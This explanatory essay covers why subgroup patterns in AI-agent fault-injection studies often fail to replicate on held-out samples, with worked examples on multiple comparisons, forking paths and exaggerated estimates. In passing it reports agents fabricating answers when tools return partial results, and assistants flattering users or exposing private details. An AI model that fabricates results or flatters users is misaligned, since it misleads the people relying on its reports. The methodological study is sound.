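# Why subgroup patterns in agent fault-injection studies can fail to replicate on held-out samples

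## How agent fault-injection studies work and why they use two samples

In a fault-injection study of an AI agent, researchers deliberately break the agent's tools and measure what it does next. An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a file reader, a database or a flight-booking service. It uses each result to choose the next call, until it gives an answer or runs out of steps. Engineers tested hardware and ordinary software this way long before agents existed. The usual reason, given by Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *MAS-FIRE*, is that deliberate faults bring on rare failures sooner, so developers can check that a small fault does not spread into a large one. *MAS-FIRE* adds that language models make this harder, because a conventional program tends to crash or time out, whereas a language model may continue from a wrong fact without reporting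 an error.

Besides measuring the average damage a fault does, researchers usually check whether it hurts some models or kinds of task more than others. They usually find some difference in their first sample of tasks, but it may disappear when they test it on tasks they had set aside. Some differences disappear because of chance, and others because the tasks are too similar to one another or the researchers changed what they measured.

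### Breaking a tool

Software called an injector sits between the agent and its tools and introduces the faults. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built one for the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface through which agents reach tools. It reads the name and arguments of each call and uses a seeded random schedule to determine whether to interfere. When it interferes, it can return an error, delay or drop the call, or let the call through and alter the reply. It then logs what it did. The injector doesn't change the agent or the tools, so it works with any agent that uses the protocol.

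A planned fault fires only if the agent makes the call it targets, and the agent may never do so. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), the fault never fired in 118 of 2,100 runs with a planned fault. One of the study's faults cuts a tool's result short, and it changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired, for instance because the result had only one row.

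Researchers have to decide whether to keep runs in which the agent never meets the planned fault. Kaynar and colleagues kept them all, which gives the effect of planning a fault. Dropping them gives the effect of meeting one, which is closer to what most readers want to know, but it lets the agent's own choices determine which runs count. The comparison then leaves out the runs in which a model avoided trouble by not using the broken tool.

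### Measuring the damage

An agent can fail even when every tool works, so its error rate under a fault doesn't show how much the fault contributed. To measure the fault's effect, researchers run the same task with the same model twice, once without the fault (the clean run) and once with it (the faulted run). Iannillo and colleagues did this for every combination of task and random seed and subtracted one score from the other. They kept the injector on during clean runs but had it pass everything through unchanged, so its presence alone could not explain a difference in scores. The average task-completion score was 8.08 out of 10 in the clean runs and 3.23 in the faulted runs.

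Where the outcome is simply right or wrong, the effect of a fault is the error rate with the fault minus the error rate without it. A subgroup is a part of the sample that shares some feature, such as the task's domain or the model's family. An interaction is the difference between the effect in one subgroup and the effect in another:

interaction = (faulted − clean error rate in A) − (faulted − clean error rate in B)

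The counts below are invented. Each of 80 tasks has one clean and one faulted run.

| Subgroup | Tasks | Wrong when clean | Wrong when faulted | Right when clean, wrong when faulted | Wrong when clean, right when faulted | Effect of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File tasks | 40 | 8 (20%) | 18 (45%) | 12 | 2 | 25 points |
| Booking tasks | 40 | 16 (40%) | 20 (50%) | 7 | 3 | 10 points |

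The fault raised the failure rate by 25 points on file tasks and 10 points on booking tasks, so the interaction is 25 − 10 = 15 points. Booking tasks seem more affected if you look only at the faulted runs, where 50% of them fail compared with 45% of file tasks, but booking tasks already failed more often without the fault.

Only the discordant pairs, those whose two runs ended differently, give information about the effect. Among the file tasks, 12 pairs went from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, a net loss of 10 tasks in 40. A task can go from wrong to right despite the broken tool because agents are partly random, and two runs of the same task can end differently even without a fault. The interaction depends on so few events that if three more booking tasks had gone from right to wrong, the effect there would have been 17.5 points and the interaction half its size.

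Real interactions can be much smaller than the invented one. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, compared two ways of organising an agent: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion, which adds a step where the agent reflects on its failures. Injected faults reduced reliability by 7.5% for ReAct and 10.0% for Reflexion. Gupta suggests that reflection may amplify the harm, based on this difference of 2.5 percentage points measured on 20 tasks.

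Some researchers filter the pairs. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) injected a fault only where the same agent had first solved the task without one. This avoids wasting runs on tasks the agent cannot do. In a study of error rates, the filter could exaggerate the fault's effect, because an agent that first succeeded by luck may fail the second time even without a fault, and that failure would be attributed to the fault. The filter is less of a problem for *SSCBench*, which measured whether the agent relied on the planted false value, because a clean run has no planted value to rely on.

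### A worked example: loud and quiet failures

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) describes a design with most of these parts. The tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark whose simulated environments, such as a file system, a trading interface and travel booking, run as ordinary Python programs. Of 400 candidate tasks, 312 met Kraishan's criteria of an environment that ran locally, three to ten user turns, and an available correct sequence of calls. Kraishan drew 24 of these with a fixed random seed, balanced them across domains, and froze the set before running any trial.

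Each task ran under five conditions, one of them without a fault. In the other four, a tool call timed out, a tool vanished, a parameter appeared to have been renamed, or a call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 percent. The first three faults showed the agent an error message, and Kraishan calls them loud. The wrong value is the quiet fault. Every fault fired at most once, and later calls worked normally, so the agent could always try to recover.

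The study tested six models, a reasoning model and an ordinary instruction-tuned model from each of three families (Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen). With two repetitions, each model ran 240 trials. A side experiment that prompted two of the models to check every result added 480 trials, for a total of 1,920. Kraishan excluded the trials in which the fault never fired and analysed the remaining 1,694.

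The main outcome was whether the agent treated the tool's result as a problem. Another language model judged this from the call, the result and what the agent wrote next, without knowing whether there had been a fault. A second outcome, recovery, was whether the environment ended in the same state as in a separate clean run by the agent's model.

| Condition | Trials in which the fault fired | Result treated as a problem | Same end state as a clean run |
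|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none planned | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 99% | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 71% | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 74% | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 97% | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents reacted to the loud faults in 91.3% of trials overall and to the quiet fault in 58.8%. In clean trials, where the call succeeded, agents still complained 26.8% of the time. Subtracting this baseline gives effects of 64.5 points for the loud faults and 32.0 for the quiet one, a difference of 32.5 points. Kraishan's 95% interval for the quiet fault's reaction rate is wide, from 45.7% to 71.2%, despite 374 trials, because the same 24 tasks recur throughout and runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes.

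The faults rank differently on recovery. Two clean runs of the same task by the same model reached the same end state only 63.3% of the time, so the "error rate" on this measure is 36.7% even without a fault. A missing tool raised it by 23.4 points. The other three faults raised it by 3 to 4 points, which Kraishan could not distinguish from ordinary variation between runs. The fault that agents noticed least was thus among the least harmful to the end state, partly because a wrong value that an agent only reads can spoil its report without changing the environment. A subgroup pattern found on one outcome may look quite different on another.

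### The comparisons such a study invites

The most obvious way to split the results is by fault type. Kraishan ran every task under every fault, which makes the comparison fairly clean. Kaynar and colleagues ran each task only under the faults compatible with it. They found that agents made up an answer in 38.3% of runs with partial results and 6.1% of runs with a locked database, but some of that gap could come from differences between the tasks run under each fault.

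In Kraishan's study, reasoning models treated fewer faulty results as problems than their counterparts in the same model family. The difference was 6.2 points for Claude, 4.0 for DeepSeek and 16.6 for Qwen. The result is clear for Qwen and unclear for DeepSeek, but that does not establish that the two families differ. Establishing that would require a separate test of the 12.6-point gap between them. The gap could also have arisen because the DeepSeek reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as text, so they never ran.

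Clean rates also differ widely between models. Two clean runs agreed 84.4% of the time for the Claude instruction-tuned model and 41.7% of the time for three of the others, so any comparison of recovery between models has to start from each model's own clean rate.

Subgroups based on domain are even smaller. Kraishan's 24 tasks span 16 combinations of domains, which leaves one or two tasks for each. Gupta used five tasks per domain and found that a ReAct agent passed every clean scheduling trial and 87.5% of the clean travel trials. With so few tasks, one difficult task can make travel booking in general look harder than it is.

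Timing also matters, because a fault early in a task leaves the agent more steps in which to recover or go astray. In Kraishan's data, timing is partly confounded with fault type. Timeouts and wrong values occurred at a median of step 2, while missing tools and renamed parameters occurred at a median of step 5 because they had to wait for the agent to call a particular tool. Kraishan therefore treats timeout against wrong value as the cleanest contrast between loud and quiet faults.

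### Why one sample is not enough

The development sample is the set of tasks researchers use to build the study. They use it to check whether the injector works, the faults fire, and the scoring agrees with a human reader. Kraishan first tried to sort agents' reactions into three kinds. The judging model and a human agreed poorly on these, so Kraishan merged them into a yes-or-no question, on which the two agreed in 85.9% of 92 trials. This was a sensible repair, and every study needs a few, but such repairs tailor the study to the development tasks.

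Researchers also notice patterns in the development sample, and a pattern noticed there is a hypothesis. Someone who looks through a dozen subgroup differences and reports the largest has selected it for its size on those tasks, and chance can help make a difference large, as can a real cause. Computing a p-value from the same runs does not correct for this selection.

Statisticians call this kind of work exploratory. An analysis is confirmatory when researchers fix the hypothesis, the sample and the calculation before they see the outcomes, preferably in a dated record called a pre-registration. Both kinds are legitimate, but it is a mistake to present exploratory work as confirmatory. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026), a study of agents that fix software bugs, keeps the two separate. The researchers sized the main experiment to detect a difference of 10 percentage points,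 which they had set in advance as the smallest that would matter to them. They then ran two replications on 20 of the tasks, one with a different agent set-up and one with a different model, and wrote that these estimates "carry no confirmatory weight". They made this disclaimer even though the rule that chose the 20 tasks ignored the outcomes and they had specified the first replication together with the main design.

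A held-out sample consists of tasks that researchers set aside, with outcomes nobody has seen when they fix the hypothesis and the analysis. A held-out replication uses these tasks to test one stated pattern from the development sample. In the invented example, the researchers would write down that the fault does more damage to file tasks than to booking tasks, specify how they will compute the interaction, and only then run the new tasks. The 15-point figure from the development sample helped them choose the hypothesis, so they need a new figure that had no influence on that choice and could contradict the first.

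Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, reported two such samples separately, with 19 families of tasks for development and 32 held out, and a difference between fault types in the first did not recur in the second. (They were measuring how much a warning message helps an agent under faults, rather than the harm done by the faults.)

Kraishan's study serves here as an example of design and data, and it has no held-out replication. Freezing the 24 tasks kept anyone from choosing them by their results, but the patterns in those results have not been tested on a second set of tasks. The large gap for Qwen needs that test more than the difference between loud and quiet faults does. Kraishan chose the faults to compare loud with quiet, and earlier researchers had already found that models have more trouble catching silent errors. Neither the study's design nor earlier research anticipated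 the Qwen gap. A replication could start with the 288 tasks that were left out of the suite, out of the 312 that passed the filters.

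## Reported cases of patterns that did and did not carry over

There is little direct evidence on how often subgroup patterns in fault-injection studies replicate on held-out samples. The closest example is Panthi and Abdelfattah's study of warning messages, in which a difference between fault types did not recur. In the other, closely related cases here, researchers noticed a pattern in how agents cope with a disturbance or respond to help, then looked for it again in more runs, in another model or in new tasks.

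### More runs of the same faults

In *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026) tested whether an agent does better when it sees written records of similar past incidents. They injected faults into a cluster run by Kubernetes, software that keeps programs running across many machines, and a single agent had to diagnose and repair them. The faults were in the cluster, not in the agent's tools. Each run earned up to 100 points (0 to 1 in the original) for noticing the fault, naming its cause, fixing it and causing no further damage.

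During a month of ordinary operation, the agent did 19% better on incidents where it had found relevant records. But it could only find relevant records if it had already solved something similar, and those incidents were probably easier for it. Odmark and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test on three injected faults, with 60 runs that had access to the records and 60 that did not. Access to the records added 3.9 points, which was not statistically significant. They attribute the drop to selection, which is plausible, but the injected faults also differed from that month's incidents, so the drop doesn't measure selection alone.

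They had also tried individual faults with three runs per condition, and later repeated some of them with more runs. The table shows how many points the records added each time.

| Injected fault | 3 runs per condition | 20 runs | Second set of 20 runs | 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing key in a stored secret | +11 | +5.8 | +10.9 | not run |
| Processor limit set too low | +17 | +9.1 | −6.8 | −3.1 |
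| Misconfigured readiness check | +14 | −3.2 | not run | not run |
| Program scaled to zero copies | +41 | not run | not run | +0.3 |

The average for the first three faults fell from 14 points to 3.9, and Odmark and colleagues say the small samples overstated effects roughly threefold. With three runs, the standard error of each average was 6 to 9 points, about as large as many of the effects. The 41-point gain arose because the three runs without records happened to time out. With 40 runs per condition, the agent scored about 91 with or without the records.

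The ranking of the faults changed too. In the first 20-run test, the records seemed to help more with the processor limit than with the missing key. In the second, they helped with the missing key and, if anything, hurt with the processor limit. Odmark and colleagues call the early processor result noise, but a change in the setup between sessions may also have contributed. Between the first 20-run test and the 40-run test, the average score with records barely moved (68.2 to 68.9), but the average without them rose from 59.2 to 72.0. That rise is more than three times its standard error, which is large to attribute to chance.

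The benefit for the missing key did persist. In the second set, Odmark and colleagues also restricted the search to the nearest 5 or 15 records, and the gain was still 9.4 and 8.3 points, respectively. They suggest that the records retrieved for the missing key described the same problem, whereas those retrieved for the processor fault mostly described memory crashes and led the agent to raise the wrong limit. This explanation is reasonable, but they arrived at it after seeing the results. Every repeat also used the same agent and faults, so it is unclear whether records help with other faults of either kind.

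### A new model

Zhang and Guo (2026), in *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?*, changed the question given to an agent but not the agent's tools. They either reworded the question or made a presentation edit, such as reordering it, changing its formatting or adding irrelevant text, and counted how often the final answer changed. Across 68 cells, most of them a combination of one model, one benchmark and one prompting method, rewording changed the answer an average of 19.7 percentage points more often than presentation edits did.

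They then tested an eleventh model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with 200 questions in each of nine cells, or 1,800 runs. The average gap was 0.84 points in the six cells that used the original prompting methods.

An earlier set of 28 cells had also suggested a subgroup pattern. Capable models showed a large gap on school arithmetic and on questions that combine facts from several articles. Weak models showed no large gap on these tasks, and no model showed one on competition mathematics. Zhang and Guo registered this pattern before looking at the eleventh model's results.

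| Sample | Capable models on the two easier kinds of task | Weak models, or competition mathematics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | +13.0 points (12 cells) | −1.6 points (16 cells) | 14.6 points |
| Eleventh model | +1.08 points (4 cells) | +0.38 points (2 cells) | 0.7 points |

Zhang and Guo count this as a replication of the direction but not of the size, because three of the four cells in the first group were positive. That is weak support, since four coin tosses give three or more heads 31% of the time. The claimed pattern is a difference between the groups, and that difference almost vanished. Zhang and Guo also report a p-value of 0.00096 for the old and new cells together, but the split was first noticed in the old cells. Those cells gave 0.0006 on their own, so adding the new model made the evidence slightly weaker.

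The proposed explanation for the small gap is that the new model is very capable and seldom changes its answer. On school arithmetic with written-out reasoning, it changed its answer after 11.3% of presentation edits and 9.2% of rewordings. This explanation may be right, but it is somewhat at odds with a hypothesis that the large gap appears in capable models.

Two claims about mechanism failed in the eleventh model, and Zhang and Guo retracted both. In earlier versions of the work, they had claimed that rewording makes an agent's steps depart from their original course sooner than a presentation edit does, and that the agent then corrects itself less often. In the eleventh model, rewording made the steps depart 0.156 steps later, a small difference but clearly in the opposite direction (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹³). The agent corrected itself after 2.4% of rewordings and 2.0% of presentation edits, which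 is no detectable difference, although rates this low leave little room for one.

Two other predictions held in the new model. Once the agent's steps had diverged from their original course, the share of steps that rewording disturbed was 0.17 higher, and from the second step on, rewording moved the agent's reasoning further from the original. Zhang and Guo also withdrew a claim that the gap grows steadily with a model's accuracy. They now propose that above some threshold, higher accuracy makes no further difference to the gap. They based this on the old and new cells together, so it still has to be tested on new data.

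A change of model can also leave the average effect intact while the subgroup pattern changes completely. Sachin Gupta (not the Gupta of *ReliabilityBench*) found this in *AgentFaultBench* (2026) when testing whether advice helps agents recover from faults. The agents worked in a private installation of GitLab, a platform for storing code and tracking issues. They had to read some files, create one issue, write a report and check the result, while Gupta injected faults such as rate limits (temporary refusals of requests that come too fast) and bursts of server errors. An agent that tried to finish with steps missing could receive either advice listing those steps or a neutral invitation to take another turn.

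Compared with the neutral message, advice changed the success rate by −8.33 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 0.00 for GPT-4.1 mini and +1.06 for GPT-4.1. The results for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 are inconclusive because some runs did not finish. The GPT-4o mini result comes from 216 pairs of runs, but it is less certain than a result from 216 independent pairs would be, because all the tasks come from three families. In 20 of those pairs, all involving rate limits, GPT-4o mini succeeded with the neutral message and failed with advice. In these failures, the agent stopped calling tools and reported that the task was incomplete, possibly because the advice included an instruction to do so if a step remained blocked.

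In a separate experiment with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, advice lowered the success rate by 7.91 points, close to the GPT-4o mini result. However, all 17 of the lost pairs involved bursts of server errors and none involved rate limits, so a registered prediction that advice does most harm under rate limits would have failed even though the average effect replicated. Part of the reason is that GPT-4o mini almost never completed the server-error tasks with either message, so advice could hardly lower its success rate on them. Sachin Gupta also changed the software version and resource settings between the experiments, so the model may not explain the whole difference.

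Sometimes the new model never produces the event that the pattern is about. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), a study of how the user's language affects agents, researchers planned to look for a failure they call collapse in another vendor's agent. The pilot produced no collapse in 120 episodes, so they dropped the test under their registered stopping rule. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a registered test in which the choice of model could affect the outcome only if an agent explicitly skipped an item. No agent did so in 120 episodes. The researchers reported a null result but said that the run had not properly tested their hypothesis, and they later repeated it with the agent and outcome they had registered.

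### New tasks

Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, tested two findings from development data on an outside benchmark, and only one held up. They study the notes an assistant keeps about a user between conversations. These notes can help the assistant personalise its answers, but they can also lead it to flatter the user or mention private details where they don't belong.

The finding that failed to replicate was about the layout of the notes in the prompt. In the design phase, with one model, the layout that Liu and Ding later chose cut failures to use a helpful note from nine of 91 cases (9.9%) to two (2.2%, p = 0.039). They then registered a comparison of two layouts on four other models. The chosen layout did better on one model, worse on another and the same on the remaining two, and no difference was close to significant. However, the comparison could not have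 shown much, because three of the four models failed in about 1% of cases or fewer even with the alternative layout.

The outside benchmark left more room for improvement. On the 300 questions that required a stored preference, accuracy was 60.3% with either layout. Over all 1,200 questions, the chosen layout lowered the failure rate by 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 2.7-point reduction to a 1.0-point increase. The original benefit of nearly 8 points is well outside that range, although the average could hide opposite effects on different kinds of question. Liu and Ding selected the same notes for both layouts, so differences in content can't explain the result.

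The finding that carried over was that filtering the notes before the model sees them helps. On development data, filtering reduced inappropriate use of personal details by 29.5 points for Qwen3.7-Max and up to 15.0 for Kimi-K2.6. For GPT-OSS-120B, the failure rate rose from 64% to 70%, a change that could be chance. On the outside benchmark, the better of two filters lowered the overall failure rate from 46.2% to 37.4%. This 8.8-point improvement is far too large to be chance, but Liu and Ding had registered targets of at least a 10-point improvement and at most a 3-point loss of accuracy on any task. Accuracy on the personalisation questions fell by 6.0 points, so the filter missed both targets. The benchmark run used only one model to write the answers, so the differences between models have not been tested on new tasks.

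A pattern can also be missing from the development data and appear later. Liu and Ding compared their filter with a random choice of the same number of notes, to check whether the filter picked the right notes or merely fewer of them. They found no detectable advantage on the development data. On the outside benchmark's factual questions, the filter failed 23.3% of the time and random choice 31.7%. They had not registered this extension separately, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, but it is a reason not to treat a null result in a small development sample as proof of no difference.

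The clearest success is Sachin Gupta's revised recovery advice, which gave the agent information from the system's record of what had run, as well as a suggested next step. For instance, if a request had succeeded but its reply was lost, the advice could supply the number of the issue the agent had created. On three familiar tasks, GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 82 of 96 runs with the revised advice and 72 of 96 with neutral feedback, a gain of 10.4 percentage points.

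Gupta then ran the same model on six related tasks that had not been used to revise the policy. With advice, the model succeeded in 161 of 192 runs, with the outcome of one other run unknown. Without advice, it succeeded in 142 of 192, so the gain was between 9.9 and 10.4 points. Advice turned failure into success in 22 pairs of runs and success into failure in two. The near-perfect match in size is partly luck, since an earlier test on the familiar tasks, with two workers instead of one, had given a gain of 16.7 points. The direction of the effect is more convincing because advice helped all three times.

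The average effect of the advice on GPT-4o mini carried over to new tasks from the same families of incident. On the familiar tasks, the effect also differed between models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did not gain from the advice, because both already completed every recoverable case whose outcome is known. The experiment on new tasks included only GPT-4o mini, so it could not test whether this difference carried over.

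Tuning on one dataset does not always transfer this well. In a pilot for *Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can help find out who benefits most from a treatment, researchers had a model repeatedly rewrite its search prompts to raise a score on the training data. The best prompts scored higher on that data but brought no such gain on held-out data. The researchers responded by hiding study outcomes from the agents and reserving an untouched test set.

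### The record in medicine

These few cases can't show how often subgroup patterns replicate, particularly as researchers choose which of their failures to publish. Medicine has a longer record, because clinical trials often report that a treatment works better in some patients than in others. In *Evaluation of Evidence of Statistical Support and Corroboration of Subgroup Claims in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2017), Wallach, Sullivan and colleagues found 117 subgroup claims in the abstracts of 64 trials. Only 46 of those claims had support from a statistically significant interaction test in the original data.

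Later researchers had tried to corroborate only 5 of those 46 claims, in a new trial or a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of several trials), and none found a significant interaction. If half of such claims were true and follow-ups never missed a true one, all five would fail about 3% of the time. Real follow-ups do miss true interactions, often because their samples are too small. The five failures are therefore a reason for suspicion, but they fall well short of showing that nearly all subgroup claims are false.

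It is more certain that hardly any researchers checked whether subgroup patterns carried over to new samples. Cost is part of the reason in medicine, where a retest can require another trial with hundreds of patients. Agent researchers have less excuse, since each set of 60 runs in the controlled test by Odmark and colleagues took about five hours and cost $30 to $60.

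## How searching through subgroups produces patterns by chance

A fault can appear to hurt one subgroup more than another even when it hurts both equally. Agents behave partly at random and any set of tasks is a limited sample, so every estimate misses the true value by some amount, typically about one standard error. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. This threshold is reliable for a single comparison chosen in advance, but not for one found by searching through many.

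### Many comparisons

If there are no real differences, each test still has a 5% chance of a significant result. For k independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

If there are no real effects, the chance that at least one test is significant at the 5% level is 40% for 10 independent tests and 64% for 20. RetryRealistic, the testbed that Kaynar and colleagues built for their study of fabricated answers, has four models and nine fault types, which makes 36 combinations. With 36 independent tests, the chance rises to 84%, and the average number of false findings is 1.8. Tests that share models and tasks aren't independent, which changes the 84% but not the average of 1.8.

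Looking for interactions greatly increases the number of possible comparisons. With six pairs of models and 36 pairs of fault types, there are 216 ways to test whether two models respond differently to two faults. If there were no real differences, about 11 of those tests would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. Kaynar and colleagues did not run these tests and gave no intervals for the 36 combinations of model and fault type, so a reader who scans them for a striking contrast is making many comparisons without correcting for how many there are.

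Luck in the search is a poor explanation for some strong patterns. In all four models, partial results led to more fabrication than any other fault. If the nine faults were equally harmful and the models' results were independent, the same fault would come out worst in all four models in about one in 729 studies. Differences between the tasks may still explain part of the pattern.

Holm's method, which Kraishan used, is one of several corrections for multiple comparisons. The researcher sorts the p-values from k tests and compares the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that is above its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false finding at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. With 36 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0014.

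Holm's method corrects only for the tests included in the count. Kraishan corrected for three tests on each outcome, one for each model family. With this correction, the Claude reasoning model noticed significantly fewer faults than its counterpart (corrected p = 0.042). But Kraishan also made the same three comparisons for whether the agent changed its next action and whether it recovered, making nine tests in total. Correcting for all nine would raise the Claude p-value to about 0.15. Neither count is wrong, but a result that is significant under only one of them is weak.

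### Choices made after seeing the data

It is harder to count the possible tests when a researcher runs only one but would have run a different one on different data. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that researchers usually do this rather than deliberately search for the best p-value. In their example, a researcher expects Democrats and Republicans to do better or worse on a maths test depending on whether the questions concern health care or the military. The researcher could explain a pattern that appears only in men by saying that men are more ideological, or one that appears only in women by saying that women are more sensitive to context. In either case the researcher runs only one test, and it seems to follow from the theory.

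Researchers can easily do the same with agents. Suppose a researcher expects reasoning models to cope better with faults. If an advantage appeared only when a tool returned a wrong value, that would make sense because spotting the error takes thought. If it appeared only when a tool returned an error message, that would also make sense because the message gives the model something to reason about.

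Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to consider tests a researcher never ran, because a p-value already depends on data nobody observed. It describes how often chance would produce a result at least this strong, and calculating that requires knowing what the researcher would have done with those other data. They don't conclude that researchers should avoid interactions, and they say they have often thought of interactions in their own work only after seeing the data. They also expect little trouble where real differences are large and measurements are precise, but subgroups in fault-injection studies are usually small and noisy, so that exception rarely helps.

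Data-cleaning decisions can have the same effect. In one study that Gelman and Loken discuss, researchers claimed that the link between men's arm size and their views on redistributing wealth depended on their social status. In the American sample, this interaction was significant only after the researchers dropped two survey questions they considered unreliable. They had a reason to drop the questions, but they might not have looked for one if the interaction had already been significant.

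Kraishan's results contain two forks of this kind, and the paper reports both branches of each. The difference in noticing between Claude's reasoning and instruction-tuned runs has a corrected p-value of 0.042 when the runs are paired by task and fault, and 0.209 in a model of all the Claude fault trials. A renamed parameter had no significant effect on recovery until Kraishan added the agent's model to the calculation, which brought the p-value to 0.024. A less careful researcher could have published only the significant branches in good faith.

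A cutoff can also create a pattern. Kaynar and colleagues call a combination of model and fault "fabrication-prone" if the agent made up an answer in at least 30% of runs and did so more often than it admitted failure. Under partial results, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 meet this definition. DeepSeek-V4 doesn't, because it fabricated answers in 22 of 81 runs (27.2%). Three more fabricated answers would have raised its rate above 30%, and the standard error of that rate is about 5 points even if all 81 runs were independent. The label makes DeepSeek look like a different kind of model, but the sample is too small to distinguish a rate of 27% from one of 30%. A cutoff of 25% would have been just as reasonable, and DeepSeek's rate is above that.

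Experiments on agents offer unusually many such choices. Those listed in Vaccaro (2026), *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, include the model, the wording of the prompt, the number of retries, the rules for reading the agent's output and the measure of success. Trying another combination takes seconds and costs pennies, and published papers usually omit the combinations that the researcher abandoned. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it, and the results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Some of that spread may reflect real differences between the models and questions used, rather than noise or analytic choices. Even so, with results this varied, a researcher could report three models that agree and leave out the ones that don't.

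Using an AI to analyze the data doesn't remove the problem of forking paths. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes an experiment by Bertran and colleagues in which AI analysts given the same dataset and hypothesis varied in their estimates and conclusions about as much as human analysts. Bertran and colleagues sorted the analysts' choices with a fixed list of categories, but about a third of the 1,120 items they recovered didn't fit, which makes it harder to correct for forking by counting paths. Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, considers a stricter significance threshold as one remedy, alongside preregistration, sensitivity analyses (repeating the analysis under other choices) and abandoning this kind of testing. Setting a stricter threshold requires knowing how many paths to correct for, and that number is usually unknown.

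### Picking the largest difference

Researchers tend to follow up the subgroup where the fault seems to do the most harm. Suppose the fault does equal harm in ten subgroups, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error. On average, the largest of the ten estimates will be 1.54 standard errors above the true value.

| Number of equal subgroups | Chance of at least one false finding | Average excess of the largest estimate | The same excess if the standard error is 7 points |
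|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 standard errors | 0 points |
| 5 | 23% | 1.16 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.54 | 10.8 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 | 13.1 |
| 36 | 84% | 2.12 | 14.8 |

A researcher who looks at 20 subgroups should expect chance alone to make the worst one stand out by about 13 points.

Comparing the most affected subgroup with the least affected makes this worse, because chance has pushed one estimate up and the other down. With ten equal subgroups, the two extremes are 3.08 standard errors apart on average. The standard error of a difference between two independent estimates is √2 times that of each estimate, so the gap averages 2.18 of its own standard errors, more than the 1.96 needed for significance. Anyone who tests the two extremes as though they had been chosen in advance will therefore find a "significant" interaction more often than not.

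The same bias, known as the winner's curse, affects leaderboards that rank models by benchmark score. In simulations for *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), the top-ranked model's raw score was higher than its true ability. A statistical correction reduced the inflation, but models with nearly equal ability remained hard to rank. Subgroups should behave similarly, in that a correction can shrink the largest estimate but can't identify the most affected subgroup from a small sample.

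### Exaggerated estimates and regression to the mean

Even when a real difference exists, selection distorts estimates of it. Gelman and Carlin (2014) show this in *Beyond Power Calculations* with three quantities. Power is the chance that a study will find a significant result, given the true effect. The sign error rate is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect.

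If the true interaction is 5 points and the standard error is 7, an estimate is significant only if it is at least 1.96 × 7 = 13.7 points from zero, so no significant estimate can be close to the true value. Out of 1,000 such studies, about 106 would find a significant interaction in the right direction, 4 would find one in the wrong direction and 890 would find nothing significant, so power is 11%. The significant estimates average 17.0 points in absolute size, which is 3.4 times the true value.

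| True interaction | Power | Significant estimates with the wrong sign | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6% | 21% | 16.5 points | 8.3 |
| 5 points | 11% | 3.4% | 17.0 points | 3.4 |
| 10 points | 30% | 0.1% | 18.1 points | 1.8 |
| 20 points | 82% | almost none | 22.3 points | 1.1 |

All four rows use a standard error of 7 points. What I find most useful here isn't for the reader to compute but

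 to notice: the average significant estimate hardly changes as the true interaction grows from 2 points to 10. A reported interaction of 17 points therefore says little about which of those values is the true one.

Gelman and Carlin apply this to a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child (p = 0.015). Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any true difference would be well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from a survey of that size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and overstate the difference eightfold on average.

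Suppose a researcher finds the 17-point interaction in a development sample and repeats the test on a held-out sample of the same size. The first estimate was the true 5 points plus about 12 points of luck, and the researcher noticed it because of the luck. Luck in the second sample is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it, so the second estimate will average 5 points. It will be smaller than 17 points about 96% of the time and will point in the opposite direction about 24% of the time. This effect, called regression to the mean, requires no change in the agents, faults or tasks, and it happens even though the interaction is real.

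The chance of a significant result in the second sample is still only 11%, so most replications of this real pattern would fail. Vaccaro cites a large 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and the replications' effects were about half as large. Some of the original effects were probably false and others exaggerated, but we can't separate the two using the overall figures.

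Correcting for multiple comparisons guards against false findings but doesn't solve the exaggeration. If the 5-point interaction were one of 36 tests, its p-value would have to be below 0.0014 to pass Holm's first threshold, which would require an estimate of at least 22.4 points. Power to detect the real difference would fall below 1%, and any estimate that passed would be at least 4.5 times the true difference.

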